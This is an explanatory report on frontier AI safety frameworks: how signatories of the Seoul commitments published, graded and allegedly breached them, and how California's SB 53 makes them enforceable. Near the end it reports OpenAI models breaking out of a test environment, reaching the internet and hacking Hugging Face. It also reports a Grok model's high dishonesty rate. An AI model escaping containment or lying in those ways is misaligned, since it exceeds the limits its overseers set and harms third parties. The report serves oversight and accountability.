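The Seoul commitments gave trackers a deadline and a document to check. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and twelve of the twenty signatories had done so by December 2025. Most of these frameworks are vague. Trackers have accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of releasing models without following their own frameworks, and California has since legally required the largest developers to follow one.

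### What the Seoul text added

One paragraph of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) covers all eight White House themes in the same order, from red-teaming to helping address the world's greatest challenges. Some of the wording is narrower or softer. For example, companies promise red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" and promise only "to work toward" sharing information. Nine of the sixteen companies that signed in May 2024 had already made the White House commitments, and Nvidia later became the tenth to sign both. xAI signed only the Seoul commitments.

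The rest of the text is mostly new. In eight numbered paragraphs, companies promise to assess severe risks, set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. They promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot stay below the thresholds. They also promise to tell the public how they are carrying out these promises and how outsiders take part.

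The Seoul commitments also have a scope clause, covering only "frontier" models, but a tracker can check whether a company's framework was online on February 10, 2025 without ranking models. Once the framework is published, a tracker can hold the company to the thresholds it chose. But the company can choose thresholds that are easy to meet, and it can change them later, since the commitments allow companies to revise their approach as long as they publish their reasons.

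Stein-Perlman went through the numbered paragraphs in May 2024, noting from memory and public information which companies already complied. He skipped two, on continued investment and internal accountability, as "too meta to evaluate". He thought a promise to write a framework was about the best promise a company could make, short of committing to a specific framework. But his exercise did not cover where companies set their thresholds or whether their safeguards were good enough, which he considered crucial. He also warned that a company might publish a basically meaningless framework without people noticing.

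### Who published a framework?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps an index of the frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Four more companies had signed the commitments by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which counts twelve published frameworks as of December 2025. The index lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

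Of the ten companies that signed both sets of commitments, eight published a framework. Inflection and IBM did not.

These gaps remained in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute recorded that Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no published framework and urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalises open models, and that users of these models can build in the safety controls they need. But that doesn't explain why Mistral could not publish the framework it had promised, since Meta has also released open models and did publish one.

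METR warns that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance, and the index does not grade quality.

### What do the frameworks contain?

The Midas Project graded the original sixteen signatories in its Seoul Tracker, released at the deadline. The letter grades covered the companies' written policies and, where there was evidence, how they had carried them out. The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten companies had failed to fulfil every part of the promise. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Meta was among the ten even though it had published a framework shortly before the summit. The tracker's maker told readers not to take the grades too seriously and described them as "one opinionated take".

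Some of the wording made it hard to tell whether a company had promised anything. Meta's framework offered security protections only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. One reader asked whether policies with such disclaimers fulfil a commitment. The objection is a good one because the Seoul text has no exception for commercial convenience or for what competitors do.

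In METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks, nine include conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight include conditions for halting its development. Cohere's framework has neither, although the Seoul commitments cover both.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on risk management, scored the contents in much more detail. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it, 10% for a bare acknowledgement and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight (all scores in per cent):

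| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 41 | 21 | 26 | **34** |
| OpenAI | 35 | 38 | 28 | 32 | **33** |
| G42 | 38 | 24 | 18 | 17 | **24** |
| Meta | 15 | 20 | 27 | 23 | **21** |
| Google DeepMind | 11 | 27 | 21 | 22 | **20** |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 13 | 7 | **18** |
| Amazon | 22 | 23 | 16 | 11 | **18** |
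| xAI | 16 | 5 | 21 | 22 | **16** |
| Nvidia | 23 | 14 | 11 | 14 | **16** |
| Magic | 10 | 8 | 14 | 12 | **11** |
| Naver | 17 | 8 | 7 | 7 | **10** |
| Cohere | 7 | 12 | 5 | 7 | **8** |

The standard is deliberately demanding because it comes from industries with decades of experience. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, even though, under the Seoul commitments, companies are supposed to say which risks they would find intolerable.

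SaferAI put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the written framework, and that Google's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind objected to an earlier round of the ratings, saying they left out some of its safety work, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

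Semafor also reported that Meta had "leapfrogged" Google DeepMind since October 2024, when Google had twice Meta's score. But SaferAI's first round covered all public documents, including research papers, and the later one covered only frameworks. Some of Meta's apparent progress may therefore come from the change in method.

G42's third place also calls for some caution because SaferAI, by its own disclosure, helped write G42's framework. An organisation that knows the criteria can help a company meet them on paper. The ratings don't test whether a company follows its framework or whether its thresholds are sensible.

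### Do companies follow their frameworks?

On its Watchtower site, the Midas Project records changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. In the group's account of its findings, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher includes three cases from February 2026 that differ a lot in strength.

The strongest case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. In its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity as a precaution and activating the associated safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

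OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company's tests and its internal safety group had found no such ability. But OpenAI admitted it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

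OpenAI published its clarification in the safety report released with the model, so outsiders could not check whether it had guided the decision. Ten months before the dispute, Stein-Perlman had written in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. So before anyone had a reason to argue about the rule, at least one careful reader had apparently understood it as the Midas Project did.

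The case against Google is weaker. On February 12, Google updated Deep Think, a mode that lets its Gemini 3 model reason for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

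The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That would contradict Google's first answer, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. If Google did run further evaluations before the release, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model without sharing the results. Google released the model before publishing its evaluation results, as it had with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

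Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, so Anthropic changed its rule rather than breaking it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* treated the change as part of a wider weakening of safety commitments, and said that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing AI they judged highly dangerous.

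Anthropic gave public reasons for the change, as the Seoul text asks of companies that revise their approach. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot keep within its thresholds. That promise does not depend on competitors doing the same.

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios noted that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns about AI, but anyone can check this finding by comparing versions of the frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page, for instance, lists four versions dated from May 2024 to April 2026.

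### xAI's framework

xAI met the deadline only in form. On the day of the summit, xAI (2025) issued a draft that it expected to apply to "future models not currently in development", so the draft placed no limits on the models it already had. The company promised an update within three months, which meant by May 10. A copy of the draft from xAI (2025), dated February 20, repeats the three-month promise, but xAI missed the later date as well.

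The full framework (xAI, 2025) arrived on August 20, six months after the Seoul deadline. It was more specific than most in setting a limit for deploying a system, a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK. This test compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. But according to Stelling and colleagues, xAI had removed thresholds for dangerous capabilities that were in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

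About a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, but its framework contains no such exception, as Stein-Perlman pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI's best defence in the text is that it called MASK an example of a test it "may use" and kept the right to change its approach. But the sentence that sets the limit, which xAI had published only days earlier, is unconditional.

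This is the clearest breach of a framework that any tracker has documented, because showing it requires comparing only two numbers, but it is weaker evidence of danger. Stein-Perlman thought that MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, and that even meeting xAI's limits would be little evidence of safety. A model could lie in 49% of the test's cases and still pass, and a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, did almost exactly that (Gallagher calls the 49% an "honesty rate", evidently meaning dishonesty).

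Checking the same limit on newer models may be harder. For its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), xAI measured dishonesty on a modified version of MASK. A score on that version cannot show whether a model would meet a limit set on the original unless the two versions are equally difficult.

### When a framework becomes law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, and bans misleading statements about compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If xAI had released Grok Code Fast 1 five months later under the same framework, a tracker could have taken the two numbers to the state's Attorney General as evidence of a violation.

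The law still lets companies write their own rules and keep their most demanding promises in a separate document. Anthropic did this just before the law took effect by publishing a compliance framework alongside its voluntary policy. Gallagher complains that the framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic could therefore drop its pause commitment without changing the document that the law enforces. Gallagher argues that independent audits would not solve this, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic was following a framework designed to be easy to follow. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, sees the law's flexibility as a strength because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to set the right standards.

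In May 2026, OpenAI also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements. The older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach. Trackers can now check whether OpenAI follows the new document's commitment to assess every new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to place it in one of three tiers for each.

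In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mentioned no tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control. The company said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, but its reported reply did not explain the missing tiers. OpenAI may have assigned tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them.

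This complaint is easier to judge than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex because readers can see that the tiers are missing without interpreting an ambiguous condition. Only the state can decide whether their absence violates the law. When Nolan asked about the Codex case in February, the Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

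California's law gives government bodies power to verify companies' claims, and New York and Illinois have followed its model. But *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. The models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).
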